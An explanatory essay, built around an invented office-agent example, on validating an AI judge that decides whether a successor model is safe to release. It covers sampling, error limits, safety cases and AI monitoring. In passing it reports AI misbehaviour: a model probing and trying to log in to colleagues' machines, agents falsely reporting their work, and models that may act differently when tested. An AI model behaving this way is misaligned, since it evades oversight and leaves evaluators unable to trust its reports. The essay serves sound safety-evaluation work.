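Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that reads email, edits files and pays invoices for office workers. The developer has trained a successor and wants the current model to judge whether the successor takes harmful actions rarely enough for release. This example and all its figures are invented.

### The decision and the judge's part in it

The developer starts by writing down the context of use:

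> Over four weeks, staff and volunteer customers use the successor for ordinary office work in 100,000 sessions. The current model uses a fixed rubric to flag each session in which the successor took a harmful action that the user had not approved. If such sessions make up less than 0.5% of the total, we will release the successor to business customers, with automatic backups of every file.

The 0.5% limit needs separate justification, because at a million sessions a week it would allow up to 5,000 harmful ones. That is tolerable only if customers can undo most of the harm, so the statement requires backups. The statement excludes deliberate misuse and rare disasters, which need separate tests because a month of office work would reveal little about either. Simulated scenarios come before the pilot and are used only to decide whether it is safe to start.

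The next step is to assign the two ratings. In NASA's table of consequences, damage is significant if a system stays degraded until someone repairs it, and catastrophic if the loss is irrecoverable. Deleting a file that has a backup is significant at worst, while leaking a medical record is catastrophic because nobody can undo the leak.

If the judge's flagged rate is the only evidence, its influence is controlling and the full standard applies to every kind of harm. The developer would then need the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the successor for each kind, which it can get only by having people grade the successor's sessions. But it could use those grades to estimate the rate of each kind of harm directly, so it would no longer need to rely on the judge alone.

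In the better plan, experts grade a sample of the pilot sessions, users report problems, and the developer has years of records on earlier models. NASA rates influence as moderate when there is limited evidence from the real system and ample evidence from similar ones. Managers may then decide how much of the standard to apply to reversible harm, but all of it still applies to leaks. The judge's job is also easier because the judge only helps choose which sessions the experts grade. Its errors therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

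### What to check the judge against

The strongest referent is what actually happened, such as a customer restoring a file or a bank reversing a payment, but it includes only harm that someone noticed. OpenAI used real events to test a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model explored other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to log in to some that belonged to other employees. Another company might call that serious, so a developer should set its severity scale before it sees what the judge missed.

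Next, experts should grade cases without seeing the judge's verdict. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, shows why these should include cases the judge passed. Its annotators checked 450 answers, half of which the judge had marked correct, and found that 22 of those 225 (about 10%) were wrong. They would have missed all 22 if they had checked only the answers the judge rejected.

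Executable checks are programs that look for harm directly. One could compare every payment in all 100,000 sessions with the user's approvals at almost no cost, and for payments it would be better than an expert. Such checks rank below experts overall because they find only the harm their author thought of. They are still worth having because their evidence does not depend on any judge. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited in AI answers, includes the use of such independent evidence among its six recommendations.

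Developers can plant flaws to test the judge on kinds of harm that are too rare in the pilot. They edit a harmless session, for instance by deleting the message in which the user approved a payment, and the judge's verdict should change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires that people decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict, and that the models that write the edits, check them and judge the result come from three different families. It also measures separately how often the judge reacts to changes that matter and how often it ignores changes that don't. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so its average would be the same as that of a judge that never changed its verdict.

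The weakest kind of referent is another, better judge. A successor may not have a better judge, since it could itself be the most capable model available. Using several judges together isn't necessarily safer. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested three frontier models as judges of mental-health conversations, found none of them reliable for grading safety, and argues against averaging their verdicts. Disagreement between judges is still an easy way to choose what people read. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a score for how risky it is to rely on a particular verdict, but warns that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when the judges share an error.

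In this case, the developer uses expert grading as its main referent. It adds user reports and payment checks for every session, and planted flaws for leaks.

### The sample and the limits

The sample has to come from the successor's own sessions. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 responses from several models, including itself, and agreed with a blinded expert 90% of the time. But the expert had graded only Opus 4.7's own responses in one of the study's conditions, so the check didn't cover the other models or conditions, a limitation the paper acknowledges. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems that control robots respond to danger, checked its judge more broadly, on 400 labelled responses drawn from every model it evaluated. Two experts graded the responses separately and then settled their disagreements. The judge's kappas with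 the experts' consensus were 0.87 and 0.86 on the benchmark's two parts. Those figures pool all the models, so they can't show whether the judge was worse on the strongest one.

The current model flags 600 of the 100,000 pilot sessions. Experts grade all 600, mixed with 3,000 chosen at random from the rest so that they can't tell which were flagged. They confirm harm in 300 of the flagged sessions, or 0.30% of all pilot sessions. This figure excludes any harm the judge missed, which still has to be estimated.

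Before the pilot, the developer wrote down that the successor passes only if a cautious upper limit on its true rate of harm is below 0.5%. The limit is the sum of two parts, one for harm the judge caught and one for harm it missed. Each part has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the sum has at most a 5% chance of being too low.

| Harmful sessions found among 3,000 unflagged | Best estimate | Upper limit | Result |
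|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.46% | Pass |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.52% | Not yet shown |
| 2 | 0.37% | 0.58% | Not yet shown |

A single missed case is enough to stop the release, although the best estimate is still well below the limit. The developer could grade more unflagged sessions and try again, but only if the plan allowed for a second attempt and set a slightly stricter limit for it. Without those conditions, the developer could keep sampling until it passed by chance.

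Experts who graded 3,600 random sessions without a judge would find about 11 harmful ones, for an upper limit of 0.51%. So the successor passes with the judge but would narrowly fail without it. If the judge had flagged 600 sessions at random, the upper limit would probably be close to 0.6% and the successor would fail. In this design, a bad judge tends to delay a release rather than cause a wrong one.

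The plan also needs a rule for inconclusive results. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026) describes a test of an AI system for local government, with baselines for quality and safety set in advance. The system clearly met the baseline for fluency, but 118 conversations were too few to tell whether it met the stricter one for safety. Even 118 flawless conversations could have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.5%. The developer in this case counts an inconclusive result as a failure to pass.

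The developer reports the upper limit along with what the calculation leaves out. Volunteers may be more careful than ordinary customers. The successor may have behaved better because it could tell that it was in a pilot. The experts may have missed some harm.

An outside group then repeats the work. It receives all 100,000 sessions without verdicts or grades, draws its own random sample, and recalculates the upper limit. It also checks the rubric for kinds of harm that the definition leaves out.

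### What would void the validation

The developer also lists in advance the events that end the validation, and what each one requires.

| Event | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| A new version of the judge, or a shift in its verdicts on a fixed set of sessions | Run the judge again on the graded sessions and recalculate |
| A rubric with new wording but the same definition of harm | The same |
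| A rubric with a new definition of harm | Experts regrade the sample as well |
| Further training of the successor, or a new successor | New sessions and new expert grades |
| Training that used this judge, or a close relative of it, to score the successor | The same, plus expert grading of the sessions the judge rated safest |
| New tools, or a new kind of customer | New sessions and new expert grades |
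| A serious incident of a kind the judge should have flagged | Stop using the judge until someone has found the cause |

Changing the judge takes little work because the experts graded the sessions themselves, so their grades stay valid. It takes much more work to change the target, since the old sessions no longer represent it. The fixed set of sessions is necessary because providers sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues note.

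When *EmbodiSafety* rescored five models with two other judges, the results changed by at most 1.5 percentage points and the same model stayed on top. A change that small hardly matters for a ranking, but 1.5 points would be three times this developer's release limit.

### Scoring the case

NASA's 2026 handbook added guidance on applying the standard to AI models, so scoring a judge by that standard is plausible. The developer sets its own thresholds at level 3 for both validation and use assessment.

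For validation, the pilot is close to real use and so counts as a representative environment, which level 3 requires. Level 3 also requires a good match for all important outputs, and NASA notes that each output can have its own domain of validation. The 300 confirmed cases break down as follows:

| Kind of harm | Cases caught | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwritten files | 170 | 0.58 |
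| Messages sent without approval | 90 | 0.42 |
| Unapproved payments | 32 | 0.21 |
| Leaks of confidential data | 6 | 0.05 |
| False reports of its own work | 2 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that all of the harmful cases that could still be hidden in the unflagged sessions, about 120, are of one kind. So the judge might be catching only one leak in 20, even with no misses in the sample. Planted leaks would help, but like other planted flaws they support level 2 at most. Because NASA gives no partial credit, the whole case scores 2 for validation.

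The developer could easily claim more under NASA's minimum for a favourable comparison. It requires only that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the referent overlap, and a range as wide as the one for leaks overlaps with almost anything. NASA therefore also requires projects to define what counts as favourable, and this developer would need to set a minimum sensitivity for each kind of harm.

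The case scores higher on use assessment, reaching level 3, because the developer has checked the judge on sessions from the pilot the judge is grading, and the task differs only slightly from the judge's earlier work. It could reach level 4 if the judge went on to grade later sessions from the same successor under the same conditions. That use would also save the most work, because each new batch would need only a small human check.

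A judge that people have checked only on earlier models scores lower on both factors.

| Evidence | Validation | Use assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions from the successor, as in this plan | 2, or 3 with enough cases of every important harm | 3 |
| Sessions from earlier models only | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| A well-argued rubric and no comparison with people or outcomes | 1 | 1 |

An earlier model is a similar system, not the real one, so even perfect agreement on its sessions supports only level 2 for validation. Checking the judge on ten earlier models instead of one would make that level more secure but wouldn't raise it. A strict reviewer might give level 1, because level 2 requires the tested cases to be within the successor's range of behaviour, and nobody knows that range yet. To reach level 3 for use, the developer would have to show that judging the successor differs only in minor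 ways from judging its predecessors, which it can't do without looking at the successor's sessions.

The plan therefore misses its validation threshold by one level, and the developer has to tell the decision-makers. The developer can then narrow the context of use. If the software stops the successor from sending files outside the customer's company, most leaks become impossible, and the release depends mainly on kinds of harm with better evidence. False reports need more cases or a separate test.

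### "People cannot grade the hardest outputs"

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make this objection in its most general form. They consider a plan in which each AI model helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe, up to systems far more capable than people. Much of that work consists of tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as judging whether test results predict real-world behaviour. Training on human approval then leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice.

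The best reply is that a developer can often make grading the work easier than doing it. An expert who could not write the successor's spreadsheet macro can still see from the logs that it deleted a client's records. The developer can give experts more time, let them run the code, and break a long session into short factual questions.

That works for actions that leave traces, but not for subtly misleading research, where the harm is in the argument. Suppose the experts answer "can't tell" for 30 of the 3,000 unflagged sessions, which is 1%, or twice the release limit. The successor fails if those sessions count as harmful, but counting them as harmless assumes something the experts couldn't determine. The honest choices are to find another referent or to withhold those tasks from release. There is no good solution yet for a developer whose product consists mainly of such tasks. Bowkis and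 colleagues think that breaking hard judgments into easier ones may fail too, because nobody has a good way to combine the easier judgments when their errors are related.

### "Release schedules leave no time"

The grading in this case would take only 1,200 hours, with two experts reading each of 3,600 sessions at ten minutes a session. Ten experts working 30 hours a week would finish in four weeks, and they can grade during the pilot as the sessions come in. The developer can write the rubric, train the experts and prepare the planted flaws before the successor exists. At $100 an hour, the grading would cost $120,000. Specialists cost more, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer doctors.

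Across 15 datasets, the paper's own method needed about a third fewer human grades to measure a judge's correlation with people. It draws 20 random sets of outputs and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them across all the outputs. People then grade only that set. The method is less useful for finding rare misses, because a fault that the judge and the other models all overlook has no effect on which set it picks.

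Staged release also allows time for expert grading. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage, where expert grading fits. A company can also change its schedule when it thinks the reason is good enough. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. But that pause came after a model had reached external systems, and it would be harder to win support for a pause to validate a judge.

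Outside review is the part that doesn't fit between model releases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months, on a single published argument. Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came out about two months apart, and at that pace such a review would end after the next model's release. Full-time reviewers with access prepared in advance could be faster, but they would still need a final version to review. If the developer keeps training the successor during the pilot, the experts will have graded a version that is never released.

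### "Human graders err too"

Experts also miss harmful sessions, and how much this matters depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose each expert misses 20% of harmful sessions. If two experts err independently, both will miss only 4%, and correcting for this raises the upper limit from 0.46% to 0.48%, so the successor still passes. If they miss the same sessions, the full 20% go unnoticed, the limit rises to 0.57%, and the successor fails. The developer can't tell which is true from how often the experts agree, because experts who make the same mistakes also agree. In the local government test, the two human graders agreed almost perfectly on the safety measures, which suggests the rubric was clear but doesn't rule out shared errors.

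The developer can measure the experts the same way it measures the judge, by mixing sessions with planted harm into the ones they grade. If they catch 57 of 60, their sensitivity is probably between 0.86 and 0.99. False alarms are easier to deal with because the experts will report harm in so few of the unflagged sessions that a third person can examine each of those reports in detail.

So the objection is a reason to check the experts, not to trust the judge more. An AI judge trained on human grades may repeat the graders' mistakes and add its own. The reply still doesn't cover harm that is harder to notice than anything the developer thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI models to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and experts have little practice looking for those.

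### Other proposals for validating judges

Several published checklists overlap with this plan. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses an AI judge. They cover the context of use, whose values the criteria reflect, what harm a wrong result could cause, when the user will retire the judge, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. The questions cover more than the plan does, particularly on how a test affects different groups of people. But they are meant for documentation and set no pass marks, so a developer could answer all 45 candidly and still release a model on weak evidence.

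The protocol from Norman and colleagues is much quicker but doesn't cover the target. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* is closer to the plan on sampling, because its six recommendations call for sensitivity and specificity and for a human-graded sample that covers each dimension. None of the three sets a limit on the target's true rate of harm and uses it to calculate how many human grades are needed, the step that makes a missed case count against release.

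### From a measured rate to a safety case

Releasing a system takes more justification than a validated rate of 0.46%. Safety engineers provide it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the worked case, the objective is that harm to customers is rare and mostly reversible, the judge's rate is one piece of evidence, and the scope is business customers with backups.

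A safety case can fail in its argument even when its evidence has been validated. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The case relied partly on the claim that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do so. The outside reviewers objected that severe harm has happened without any stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Even a perfect judge of stealth would not have fixed this flaw in the argument. The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since it relies on the model lacking certain abilities and developers keep improving some of them.

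Engineers call a doubt that could defeat a safety case a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a safety case that builds on DeepMind's. One is that a model might recognize a test and change its behaviour. The table rates this as serious for the argument that the model is incapable of harm, but irrelevant to the arguments that rest on outside controls. Likewise, the office agent's backups and blocked file transfers work even if the successor behaved better than usual during the pilot, so they support the release even if that behaviour misled the judge.

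Controls add less protection if they depend on the same model that judged the successor. If the current model also monitors the successor after release, it may miss the same actions it missed in the pilot. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment can be badly wrong for this reason even when each piece of evidence is correct.

Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. A case written at the end to justify a release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety". OpenAI has moved some way towards starting earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier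 reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For the office agent, starting earlier would mean recording during training whether the current model, or a close relative of it, had scored the successor's work. By the pilot, it would be too late to choose a judge that had not scored that work.
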